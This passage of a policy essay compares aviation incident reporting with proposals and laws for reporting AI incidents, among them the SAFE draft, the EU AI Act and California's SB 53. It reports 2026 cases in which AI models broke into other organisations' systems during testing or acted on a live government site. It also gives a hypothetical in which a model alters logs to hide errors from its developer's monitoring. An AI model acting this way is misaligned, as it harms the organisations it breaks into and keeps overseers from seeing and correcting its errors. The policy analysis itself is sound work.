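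The FAA's air traffic organisation had access to most of this information and did not recognise the danger. Between June 2022 and May 2025 its automated system flagged 874 events around the airport for review. The reviewers mainly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, and classified none of the events as near midair collisions. The FAA also could not produce records of the annual helicopter route reviews that its own orders required.

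Some controllers did recognise the danger. After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, a working group at the airport's control tower proposed moving or closing that part of the route. It repeated the proposal in later years, and members recalled getting little explanation of why managers did not adopt it. The group also asked the FAA to mark danger spots on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused, partly on the grounds that the term "hotspot" applied to movements on the ground.

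Helicopter operators were also largely unaware that airliners' collision-avoidance systems often reacted to their helicopters. One operator changed its procedures after it found out. The Army did not take part in ASIAS and did not routinely monitor its helicopters' flight data. Its reporting systems contained no pilot reports of near collisions in the area, and the brigade's pilots had filed no hazard reports of any kind in the year before the crash.

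The NTSB found that trust varied within the FAA. Controllers at the tower said they felt comfortable using their confidential reporting scheme, and filed about 40 reports a year. But some staff in the wider air traffic organisation feared retaliation for raising safety problems, and one specialist would speak to investigators only after she retired. A promise not to punish people for a written report evidently does not protect them when they argue with a manager about the problem.

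The collision is strong evidence that reporting schemes cannot prevent accidents by themselves, though not that they are useless. Pilots and controllers had described the hazard, some of them repeatedly, but as in 1974, the FAA received warnings and did not act in time. ASRS gave people a safe way to send a warning, but nobody had a duty to fix the hazard or explain publicly why they had not. An AI scheme that copied only ASRS's confidentiality would have the same weakness.

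In January 2026 the NTSB found that the causes of the collision included the FAA's placement of the helicopter route and its failure to review data and act on recommendations. Poor data sharing among the FAA, aircraft operators and others was a contributing factor. The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* makes 50 new recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA. The board asked the FAA to define a close encounter objectively, publish a database of such encounters, and promptly tell operators when their aircraft were involved in one.

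The FAA removed the dangerous section of the route from its charts in March 2025. But on 14 September 2026 the NTSB said the FAA's responses to 11 of the 33 recommendations were unacceptable (Shepardson, 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are 'unacceptable'*). The board uses this label when an agency rejects a recommendation, offers an inadequate alternative or takes too long.

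The best-known dispute is over ADS-B In, equipment that shows pilots the broadcast positions of other aircraft. Homendy said it could have warned the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision and the helicopter's crew 48 seconds before. The FAA had not said whether it would write a rule requiring the equipment. Instead, the agency pointed to its reviews of helicopter routes in several cities and an order to keep helicopters and airplanes apart.

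In July the head of the FAA said the agency could act on the equipment without Congress but would prefer direction from lawmakers. The House and Senate had each passed a bill by then but had not agreed on a law by mid-September.

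## Proposals for no-blame AI incident reporting, from 2023 to the SAFE draft

News stories are a poor way to learn from AI failures because they usually appear only after a system has harmed someone. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties made a similar point in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2023, when catalogues of AI incidents relied on media reports. Shrishak proposed a voluntary, confidential and non-punitive scheme like aviation's, with incentives for the people who design, develop and deploy AI to report near misses as well as harmful incidents. Later proposals specified who should receive the reports and what people or companies would get in return for sending them.

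### A federal hub

In June 2024 the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, published *Message Incoming*, a proposal for a national AI Incident Reporting Hub (Croxton, Robusto et al., 2024). Companies, researchers, civil society groups and the public could report to the hub voluntarily. It would accept hazards as well as incidents, so a laboratory could report a dangerous capability it had found in a model before release. Croxton, Robusto and colleagues estimated that the hub would cost $10–25 million a year.

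The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards body, would probably run the hub. Croxton and colleagues chose NIST because it works closely with companies but does not punish them, the same reason the FAA chose NASA. People reporting incidents could give their names only to the hub's staff, and employees would have legal protection against retaliation. Contributors who let the hub share a redacted version of their report would get earlier or fuller access to everyone else's.

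The early access is a clever incentive because it costs little and gives companies something they can use. The protection is weaker than in ASRS, however, because the hub's staff could pass incidents to the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission, taking unspecified "steps" to limit retribution. NIST is also part of the Commerce Department, which took part in restricting Anthropic's most capable models in 2026, so a company might now hesitate to report incidents to any part of that department.

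### Industry groups and outside researchers

Companies could also share reports among themselves. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025), an Oxford study, examines how industry groups improved safety in aviation and nuclear power. Trager also led the IAIO proposal. The study draws four lessons from each industry and uses them to make five recommendations for AI industry groups and two for national regulators. It concludes that voluntary schemes can play an important part in reducing AI risks without overburdening companies, because companies have the expertise and the money.

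One of the groups they had in mind, the Frontier Model Forum, has since tried this. Under an agreement between several leading developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, members tell one another about exploitable flaws, unauthorised access to their models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. But the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found that the details of how companies use the agreement are unclear. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much members share.

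People outside AI companies also find flaws, but they often have nobody to tell. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre, Appel and 32 co-authors, 2025) describes researchers who keep quiet because they lack legal protection, or who tell only one developer about a flaw that affects several. It proposes a standard report form, legal wording that developers could adopt to protect good-faith research, and rewards for finding flaws. A new Disclosure Coordination Center would send each report to every company affected. The proposal protects people who report flaws but not the companies that caused them.

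### Nine industries and a failed copy of ASRS

The most thorough study of the options is by Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. They reviewed reporting in nine US industries, including aviation, nuclear power, railways, medicines and dams, and identified seven choices that the designer of any scheme has to make:

- whether the goal is to learn from failures or to hold someone accountable;
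- who reports, and to whom;
- whether to cover safety, security or rights;
- how far a danger must develop before it counts;
- whether reporting is voluntary or compulsory;
- who may know the reporter's identity;
- what the recipient does with the report.

The choice between learning and accountability as a scheme's purpose constrains most of its other design choices. A company will not volunteer its mistakes to an agency that may fine it for them, so a scheme meant for learning usually needs confidentiality and a recipient that cannot enforce rules. A scheme meant for accountability needs names, evidence and penalties. Few schemes try to do both, and Wei and Heim suggest building separate ones.

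They also make a good case for collecting near misses. In one hospital study they cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. If AI failures follow a similar pattern, a scheme that covers only serious harm will miss most of the useful evidence.

Wei and Heim call ASRS the "gold standard" for voluntary reporting, but its best-known copy, the Federal Railroad Administration's confidential scheme for close calls, has done badly. Only 23 of 800 US railway companies joined, and some of those left because they thought it ineffective. The Federal Railroad Administration, like the FAA, had NASA run its scheme, so NASA's neutrality cannot fully explain ASRS's success. ASRS probably also succeeded because a pilot can write to NASA whether or not the airline approves, while a railway worker can use the rail scheme only if the employer has joined.

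Wei and Heim doubt that ASRS will transfer easily to AI. Developers compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical information. The FAA runs some of its other voluntary programmes with trade unions, which barely exist in AI companies. Harm from a general-purpose model may show up in a bank, a school or a hospital, so no single group of professionals sees most of it, the way pilots and controllers do in aviation. The FAA's friendly relationship with airlines helps voluntary reporting, but a similar relationship in AI could leave the regulator under the industry's influence.

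### Who learned of the 2026 incidents, and from whom

During a security evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI models gained unauthorised access to the systems of several organisations, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Hugging Face's security team had detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI's team contacted it, according to *Open Secure AI Alliance Proposes SAFE Framework for AI Security Incidents* (Mboizi, 2026). A reader's comment on a CircleID article dates the detection to 16 July and OpenAI's public disclosure to 21 July.

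Other developers then searched their own records and quickly found similar incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed before, according to Matias and Zhang (2026) in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*. In October Anthropic disclosed further unintended actions by its models during testing, some on a live government website in May and August. Anthropic had itself reported these to the government (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

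The public heard about the year's incidents from outside researchers, government evaluators, AI companies and the companies the incidents affected. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, describes this as a sign of important gaps in the existing reporting rules.

No-blame reporting cannot reveal incidents that developers have not noticed. A pilot who descends too early usually finds out within minutes and must then decide whether to report it, but some AI developers did not know about their own incidents until another company's disclosure prompted them to look. A promise of immunity would not have led them to report any sooner. Developers also need to search their records routinely, as airlines do with flight data.

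### What SAFE members would report, and when

Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance about a week after the Hugging Face incident became public. On 4 August the alliance published a draft of the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE, for comment. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) names Cisco, CrowdStrike, Nvidia and Red Hat among its drafters, along with Hugging Face, one of the companies the OpenAI models had broken into. It also cites ASRS as an example to learn from.

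AI developers, companies that use AI, cloud providers and independent researchers could all take part. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, members would agree to report an incident in which an AI system

- accesses or exploits someone else's system without authorisation;
- breaches confidential information; or
- keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission.

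Members would also report certain near misses. They would have to report an event whether or not anyone intended it. If an agent attacked a real company because it mistook the company's network for a simulation, the member would still have to report the attack.

Members would have to preserve the prompts the agent received, the record of its steps, the tools it used, and the identities, permissions and credentials it acted under. The deadlines below combine reports from Axios and Cybersecurity Dive. The example dates assume that a member discovers an incident on Monday 1 February 2027 and that every deadline is counted from discovery.

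| Deadline | What the member does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Tells the organisations affected | 1 February |
| 72 hours | Tells customers whose data it has credible reason to think was exposed | 4 February |
| Four business days | Sends SAFE a first confidential report | 5 February |
| 30 days | Publishes a preliminary factual report, where appropriate | 3 March |
| 90 days | Reports progress on fixing the problem | 2 May |

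The first two deadlines are the most valuable, because they let an affected organisation change its passwords or disconnect a server while the damage is still small. The 30-day deadline is much weaker, because a member could delay its public report for security, legal or investigative reasons, and a company facing a lawsuit will nearly always have a legal reason.

SAFE would review failures across the whole system, including the model, its safeguards, the tools it could use and the people supervising it. It might then publish tests, detection rules and recommended settings for other organisations to apply directly, which would be more practical than most accident reports. But SAFE's scope is narrow. A chatbot that gave thousands of people dangerous medical advice would not obviously trigger any of the three duties above, although it would easily fall within the scope of the Federation of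 American Scientists' hub.

SAFE is still a proposal. On 2 September, Nvidia handed the Open Secure AI Alliance over to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. At about that time, the alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as its current request for comments. By early December there was no public sign that SAFE had begun to collect reports.

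The alliance has more than 120 members, including Microsoft and Mistral, but The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation* noted in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were not among them. This is a serious gap, since their models were involved in the incidents that prompted the draft. According to Techzine's *Open Secure AI Alliance moves to the Linux Foundation*, both companies support another Linux Foundation project, which coordinates repairs to open-source software. They are evidently willing to work with the foundation, but may be less enthusiastic about an alliance that Nvidia, a supplier, founded to promote open models. Nvidia's chief executive said he created it because closed AI had blocked Hugging Face's investigation and an open model had helped contain the intrusion.

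### How SAFE differs from ASRS

The table compares the two schemes on Wei and Heim's seven choices and on legal protection.

| | ASRS | SAFE draft |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning | Learning |
| Who reports, and to whom | Individuals, to NASA | Mostly organisations, to an exchange that participants would govern |
| Subject | Aviation safety | Mainly security incidents involving AI |
| How far the danger has developed | Hazards and near misses; accidents lose protection | Near misses and actual breaches |
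| Duty to report | None | Members agree to report listed events |
| Identity | NASA removes names and keeps no copy | Confidential report, but affected organisations hear directly |
| What happens next | Alerts, a public database and a monthly bulletin | Joint analysis, with guidance and some findings made public |
| Legal protection | The FAA may not use the report and waives some penalties | None |

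The SAFE draft promises neutral governance, with no company or part of the industry in control. It would admit government agencies only as "non-controlling observers". In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a commercial pilot and former UN official, objects that this arrangement has no equivalent of NASA, a public body with no commercial interest in the result. Accascina once misunderstood a controller and briefly entered the controlled airspace around a busy airport without clearance. Accascina then filed an ASRS report, partly because it went to neither the regulator nor an employer.

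Hiding a company's identity would also be much harder than hiding a pilot's. A report about an unnamed airliner at an unnamed airport could come from thousands of crews. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and an expert might recognise one from the way its agent works. The other duties SAFE imposes would often reveal the name, since the member must contact the organisations affected and may have to publish a report. Confidentiality could cover the technical details but probably not the fact that a particular company had an incident.

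ASRS keeps individual reports confidential but publishes the lessons, and Accascina wants SAFE to do the same. Exceptions to publication should be narrow, time-limited and open to review, and the company involved should not decide alone whether a lesson is safe to publish. Some exceptions will be necessary because a description of a security flaw, unlike one of a confusing runway sign, can help an attacker. A time limit would deal with most such cases, since the danger usually falls once everyone has had a chance to fix the flaw.

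Nvidia's Justin Boitano confused two parts of the aviation system in comments to Axios. He said the programme followed NASA's ASRS, and compared the "harness", the software that connects a model to its tools and can monitor everything the model does, to a flight recorder. ASRS does not use flight recorders. University of North Dakota's *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (2025) explains that they are used to investigate accidents and monitor routine flights. However, recorders would have suited the undiscovered incidents of 2026 better than voluntary reports.

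Investigators' evidence needs a different kind of protection from incident reports. An ASRS report no longer identifies anyone once NASA has processed it, but SAFE members would keep complete logs showing which company's agent did what, and when. In aviation, Annex 13 discourages states from releasing cockpit recordings and witness statements for purposes other than investigation, but SAFE has no such rule. TinyFish's *Flight recorders without immunity* quotes the draft's statement that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights", and points out that a plaintiff's lawyer could demand the logs a member had kept for everyone's benefit.

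### Whether to protect companies that report

The alliance expects members to report without legal protection because cybersecurity companies already share information about threats. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios there had been "very little pushback". But SAFE would ask a company to report how its own product attacked somebody else, which is far more likely to lead to a lawsuit than the usual threat report, in which a company describes a criminal's attack on it.

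A simple example shows the difficulty. Suppose a company's agent damages another firm's records, and the company would owe $10 million if the facts came out. It thinks there is a 20% chance that someone will trace the damage to it anyway. If it keeps quiet, its expected cost is

0.2 × $10 million = $2 million

If the company reports, it pays its victim the full $10 million. Waiving a regulator's fine of, say, $1 million would hardly affect the company's decision to report. To make reporting attractive through immunity alone, the law would have to cancel most of what the company owes the victim.

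Some evidence suggests that legal protection encourages candour. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from disclosure in lawsuits. They also warn that companies may keep fewer records if they expect those records to be used against them. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* therefore proposes that regulators offer "safe harbors", which would protect companies from liability arising from their participation in a reporting scheme. GovAI recommends piloting such arrangements first.

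The objection to no-blame reporting is that a careless company could break into someone's network, file a form and avoid the consequences. Justin Philip Flores, a reader who commented on Accascina's article, thought lawmakers would find it hard to offer AI companies the kind of immunity that pilots get. He added that controllers can see an aircraft stray off course even if the pilot doesn't report it, while the public learned of the AI incidents only when companies chose to disclose them.

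ASRS supports company immunity less than either side tends to assume. Its waiver covers inadvertent mistakes but not accidents. On these terms, an AI company might get a waiver for a near miss, but not for a breach of another company's systems, which resembles an accident. A company that knowingly ran a dangerous test without proper safeguards would have trouble calling the result inadvertent. ASRS also does not stop an injured passenger from suing, so protecting an AI company from its victims' claims would go further than the protection any pilot receives.

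Companies also sometimes report without protection. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, describes two small organisations that published accounts of the same incident on the same day in November, after one's test went wrong and affected the other's website. Neither was legally required to publish. Neely thinks each was honest because it was certain the other would publish. In the example above, this would raise the chance of discovery from 20% to nearly 100%, so a company would save almost nothing by staying silent.

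Immunity therefore matters more when only the company knows about an incident than when a victim is likely to notice it. GovAI recommends more reliable ways to trace an agent to its operator, which would help with incidents that victims are likely to notice. If tracing raised the chance of discovery to 90%, staying silent would cost the company $9 million on average, close to the cost of reporting.

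### Protecting staff instead

Lawmakers could protect the individuals who report without changing the company's liability. This is closest to what ASRS does, and it would avoid the main weakness of the rail scheme, because an engineer could report without waiting for an employer to join. It would also cover many near misses. For example, an engineer who gives an agent the wrong permissions and corrects the error before anything happens has little reason to report it, even though others could learn from it.

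The protection would have to take a different form, however. A pilot fears losing a licence, and the FAA can promise not to suspend it. AI engineers need no licence, so they fear dismissal or a lawsuit for breaking a confidentiality agreement, which only employment and contract law can prevent. Anonymity would often fail as well, since perhaps five people know about a particular test and their manager could guess who wrote the report. Engineers can describe what happened but usually have no right to hand over the logs, so their reports would be much better at revealing a problem than at establishing its cause.

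### A public custodian

A public body, rather than an industry exchange, could receive the reports. Outsiders would find it easier to trust, and it could publish lessons that embarrass a large member. Accascina does not want governments to run SAFE or read its confidential reports, but wants public institutions to help define incidents and spread the lessons. One such institution is the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries that already tracks AI incidents. Accascina would settle the role of public institutions at the start, because the body that manages internet domain names took roughly twenty years to gain international legitimacy after industry had taken the lead.

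Choosing an institution to receive reports is difficult in the United States. In October the White House's AI task force asked Emil Michael, who oversees research and engineering at the Department of War, to work out how laboratories should report incidents to the federal government, according to Hoefer. His department can act quickly on a serious breach, but it also buys AI systems. A company that hopes for a contract may therefore be reluctant to report every near miss to it, whereas NASA had no comparable power over the pilots who reported to it.

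Even a well-chosen custodian would solve only part of the problem. NASA cannot give a court a pilot's name it no longer has, but an AI company would still have its own logs after reporting an incident, and a court could order the company to produce them. A central store of agents' credentials and details of unrepaired flaws would also attract thieves. The custodian should probably hold short reports and leave most of the raw evidence with the companies, which would have a duty not to destroy it.

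### Compulsory reports with limits on their use in court

The law could also require companies to report and restrict what a court may do with the report. In the earlier example, a $50 million penalty for concealment would change the expected cost of silence to

0.2 × ($10 million + $50 million) = $12 million

This is more than the $10 million cost of reporting, so the company is better off reporting even though it still owes its victim the full amount. A duty to report also stops an honest company from looking worse than a rival that keeps quiet. GovAI would extend mandatory reporting to near misses and require independent investigations of the most serious cases.

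The restriction on courts could be narrow. Suppose a company's report admits that its staff should have checked an agent's permissions. The victim's lawyer could not quote that admission to prove negligence, but could still demand the logs, question the staff and prove the same thing from other evidence. The law would have to state that putting a fact in a report does not make it secret, because otherwise companies would use their reports to keep damaging facts out of court.

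Wei and Heim cite evidence that compulsory reporting can change behaviour. Kesari found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by about 10%. But some of these laws exempted encrypted data, and companies failed to report breaches in which thieves had also taken the encryption key. An AI company could exploit a vague definition of a near miss in a similar way, and a regulator would find it hard to prove that an unreported near miss had happened.

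Compulsory reporting suits actual breaches better than near misses. A victim or an investigator can often establish that a breach occurred, and the victim needs to know about it whatever the effect on the company. Reporting of near misses depends much more on the candour of the people who saw them, so it belongs in a confidential scheme that protects staff. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) recommended a similar mixture of compulsory, voluntary and citizen reporting two years before SAFE. SAFE puts breaches and near misses into one scheme, where the fear of being sued over a breach may discourage members from reporting either.

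## AI incident-reporting laws compared with aviation's mandatory reporting

In European aviation, *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) requires pilots, controllers and mechanics to report near misses as well as accidents, and protects them by limiting how anyone may use their reports. The AI laws passed since 2024 also require reporting, but mostly after someone has been hurt, and they give the company that reports little protection.

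### What European aviation staff must report

The duty applies to individuals. Captains, air traffic controllers, ground handlers and people who design, build or repair aircraft must report events that may pose a significant risk to safety. Under the Regulation, an "occurrence" includes anything that could endanger an aircraft or a person if not corrected, so a near miss can count as well as a crash. EASA's *How will Regulation (EU) No 376/2014 contribute to enhance aviation safety?* explains that a second regulation, from 2015, lists the types of event that must be reported. Staff can report anything else through a voluntary channel, which every aviation organisation must provide.

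A person normally has 72 hours to report an incident to their employer. The employer then has 72 hours to tell the national authority, or EASA if EASA certified the employer. If the employer's analysis shows a safety risk, the employer must send its preliminary results and planned remedies within 30 days of the original report, and should normally finish the analysis within three months. If the remedy is inadequate, the authority must make sure the employer does more. ASRS has no equivalent of this last step. Such a step might have helped with the helicopter route in Washington.

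National incident databases must not contain anyone's name, and governments and companies must not use reported information to attribute blame or liability. A state must not start proceedings over an inadvertent breach it learned of only through a report, although national criminal law can override this. Employers must not penalise staff for what they report, and each state must have a body that hears complaints about employers who do. These protections do not cover wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk.

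States must set penalties for breaking the Regulation. A state can therefore punish a pilot for hiding an honest mistake, even though it could not have punished her if she had reported it.

Authorities store the reports in a standard format that uses ICAO's classification of events, and must copy them to a European Central Repository within 30 days of entering them in the national database. Every aviation regulator and accident investigator in the EU has full online access. Airlines, manufacturers and foreign authorities can request extracts, but they normally get only anonymised or combined data about other companies' equipment. According to EASA's 2025 slides, *AI for Safety Data Management*, the agency alone had sent 45,220 occurrences to the repository. Coding them takes so much work that EASA wants to automate part of it with AI.

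### What the AI laws require

The AI laws make companies responsible for reporting. The EU AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help control a power grid, and for the most capable general-purpose models, which it classes as posing "systemic risk".

| Law | Who reports | Main trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
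| EU aviation rule | Staff, then their employer | An event that could endanger an aircraft or person | 72 hours for each | Employer, then national authority or EASA | Set by each state |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider | Serious harm that has happened | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authority | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU AI Act, most capable models | Provider | Serious harm that has happened | "Without undue delay" | EU AI Office | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
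| California, SB 53 | Frontier developer | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or an emergency authority | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developer | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million |

Under Article 73 of the AI Act, a serious incident is one that "directly or indirectly leads to" death; serious damage to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). The definition does not cover near misses. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*, the provider must investigate the incident without altering the evidence. The law firm Latham & Watkins warns of possible lawsuits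 from people affected, in addition to any fine.

In 2025 the European Commission expected Article 73 to apply from August 2026. But in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so it will have little practical effect until those rules apply.

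Providers of the most capable models have had to report serious incidents since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. The details are in a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission accepts as an adequate way to show compliance, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The code sets deadlines of two to 15 days, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which would presumably cover an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face in July 2026. Its third draft asked companies for the chain of events and a root cause analysis (*Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, 2025), which is much closer to an accident report than to a short notification.

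California's law, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
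- outside a test designed to provoke it, a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The California State Assembly describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Only the deception category can apply before anyone is harmed.

California exempts AI incident reports from its public records law, but the state may pass them to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The law's reporting section, as published on the legal research site Counsel Stack, does not bar these recipients from using a report against the company that wrote it. The public will get only an anonymised yearly summary, the first due on 1 January 2027.

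New York's RAISE Act takes effect on the same day and applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The version lawmakers passed in June 2025 would also have covered some safeguard failures that had not yet caused harm. Later amendments brought the definition of an incident close to California's. The New York law does not prevent a company's own report from being used against it either.

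Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is broadly similar to both and also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor with good access might find near misses that the company had no duty to report.

The EU's 3% fine would be €600 million for a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, while California's maximum fine is $1 million. California also fines only developers with revenue above $500 million, so a smaller frontier developer must report incidents but faces no fine under that law if it fails to.

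### One near miss under five laws

Suppose on Monday 1 March 2027 an air traffic controller in Belgium is using an assistant that suggests altitudes. The assistant runs on a frontier model from a large Californian developer. The assistant suggests 31,000 feet for one airliner, although another is already flying at that altitude. The controller passes on the instruction, notices the conflict 20 seconds later and corrects it while the aircraft are still eight miles apart.

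Under the aviation rule, the controller must report the potential collision to her employer by Thursday 4 March. If she reports it that day, the employer has until Sunday 7 March to tell the Belgian authority. If the authority enters the report in its database on 10 March, the report must reach the European Central Repository by 9 April. A regulator in Spain that is considering the same assistant could then read about the problem.

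None of the AI laws would clearly require a report:

- **EU AI Act:** There was no serious harm, so there was no serious incident. The Act also leaves most aviation equipment to EASA's own rules, but a power company that cancelled a dangerous command in time would have nothing to report either.
- **California and New York:** Nobody was hurt, and the model did not deceive its developer.
- **Illinois:** The answer would probably be the same, since the law is so similar.

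The developer might not hear about the mistake. The Regulation lets makers of air traffic systems request data from the repository, so the assistant's manufacturer could ask for it. But the list of those who may ask does not mention companies that supply a general-purpose model to such a manufacturer.

Suppose the manufacturer passes on the news, and on 8 March the developer discovers that its model has been altering logs to hide errors from the developer's monitoring. If this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, the developer must tell New York by 11 March and California by 23 March. The AI Act would still not require a report, and neither state would have to tell Belgium.

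The American laws thus catch one especially worrying kind of near miss but ignore ordinary errors until they cause harm.

### Separating the report from the penalty

According to Ansari's summary of *Incident reporting and investigation under the AI Act* (2026), Michael Chatzipanagiotis argues that the EU should bring two aviation principles into the AI Act: separating incident reports from liability and creating independent investigation authorities.

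The argument for decoupling starts from the conflict Wei and Heim describe between accountability and learning, which also exists between the aims of the AI Act. In its draft guidance, the European Commission (2025) wants incident reports both to make providers take responsibility and to help authorities act quickly. A provider that submits an honest root cause analysis may give the authority most of the evidence it needs to impose a fine. The provider's lawyers will therefore want to disclose as little as the law allows, and the authority may learn that a system failed but not why.

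Under the AI Act, the provider investigates its own incident, whereas serious aviation accidents are investigated by an authority independent of both the airline and the regulator. Ansari warns that without this separation, operators tend to suppress reports and regulators tend to politicise them. The FAA's part in certifying the 737 MAX illustrates why a regulator should not be the only one to investigate a failure it may have helped cause.

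Volunteers have tried to fill some of the gap with public databases of AI incidents. But *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) points out that these databases cover many industries and lack the investigators that aviation has. An AI investigator would need the power to demand logs and question staff, along with experts who could understand the answers.

A body that investigates AI accidents would not have to investigate every incident. According to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), airlines and hospitals carry out hundreds or thousands of routine investigations a year themselves, often within days or weeks. Existing bodies can also cover some serious cases, as the NTSB has done for accidents involving Tesla's semi-automated cars and an Uber test vehicle. The biggest gap is when a general-purpose model fails in a bank or a power company, where no accident investigator has a clear role.

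There is also a good case for penalties. Without them, a company that expects bad publicity can keep quiet. Aviation's protection from punishment is easiest to justify for a pilot or mechanic who could lose their livelihood over a momentary lapse. A large AI company, by contrast, decides how much to spend on safety, and it may spend too little if it faces no penalty for its mistakes.

Much of the disagreement goes away if the law treats failure to report separately from the incident itself. Regulation 376/2014 penalises failure to report but restricts how reports can be used. Authorities can still take any action needed for safety, so they could suspend a dangerous system based on a report without using that report to fine anyone. The AI Act could do the same by fining companies heavily for concealing incidents and restricting the use of their reports unless they knowingly ignored an obvious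 danger.

### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

The worry about enforcement is realistic. In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began that summer. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026).

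Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. It told Axios that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). The FTC is relying on its long-standing power over unfair or deceptive business practices, so it did not need a new AI law. Anthropic said the investigation could be costly and could force changes to how it designs its models.

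There is no public evidence that the FTC has used a report filed under a state's AI law, but it could. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework. A company might promise in its framework that staff will watch every high-risk test, then admit in an incident report that nobody watched one of them. California may send that report to the federal government, where the FTC could treat the admission as evidence that the company had deceived its customers.

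This may well be just, because the FTC should be able to act when a company makes false promises about safety. But a company's lawyers will now read every draft report with the FTC in mind. They may also advise the company to promise less in its framework. Barring the FTC from using the report itself in its case, while still allowing the underlying evidence, would reduce the first problem while weakening enforcement only modestly.

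### Why there is no international exchange

The OECD has done the most to standardize how governments describe AI incidents. Its *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (2025) proposes 29 items of information for a report, on subjects such as the harm, the people affected and the AI system involved. Seven are mandatory. The OECD also distinguishes incidents, which have caused harm, from hazards, which plausibly could, so its definitions can cover near misses. The European Commission wants reports under the AI Act to match the OECD's framework where possible.

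But the common form does not require anyone to report an incident. Those seven items are "mandatory" only in the sense that a report without them is incomplete, and no government has to send the OECD its confidential reports. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor searches the web for news stories, so it would not find the Belgian controller's near miss unless a journalist reported it.

The G7's Hiroshima AI Process, launched in 2023, collects information about companies' policies rather than reports of each incident. Companies agreed to a voluntary code of conduct for advanced AI, and since February 2025 they have been able to answer a public OECD questionnaire about how they apply it. A company might explain how it tests models, protects their weights and handles incidents. The answers help outsiders compare companies' policies, and are closer to an airline's published safety manual than to reports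 from its pilots.

Aviation's international exchange of incident reports works because national authorities have reports to send and a duty to send them. Many governments have neither for AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* found that ten of the twenty had no AI incident-reporting duty of their own, although two of those ten, France and Germany, will rely on the EU's. Australia had 45 relevant provisions on AI and the United Kingdom had 44, but only two in each country covered serious incidents.

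Even governments that collect reports may be unable to combine them. The AI Office could receive a report of a breach within five days while California receives nothing because nobody was injured. If both received reports, those reports might use different definitions of the incident, and neither recipient would have to share its report with the other. The EU and the American states could begin by agreeing to exchange anonymised reports in the OECD's format. They would also need to agree on how recipients may use them, since a developer that trusts the AI Office with a candid account may not want the FTC to read it.

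## What the AI declarations of 2023 to 2025 took from aviation

Between 2023 and 2025, governments met at three AI summits and adopted two texts on AI at the United Nations. They supported safety testing and some sharing of information, but did not set up an international body to audit states or promise regulators the power to block a model's release.

### Seven texts compared

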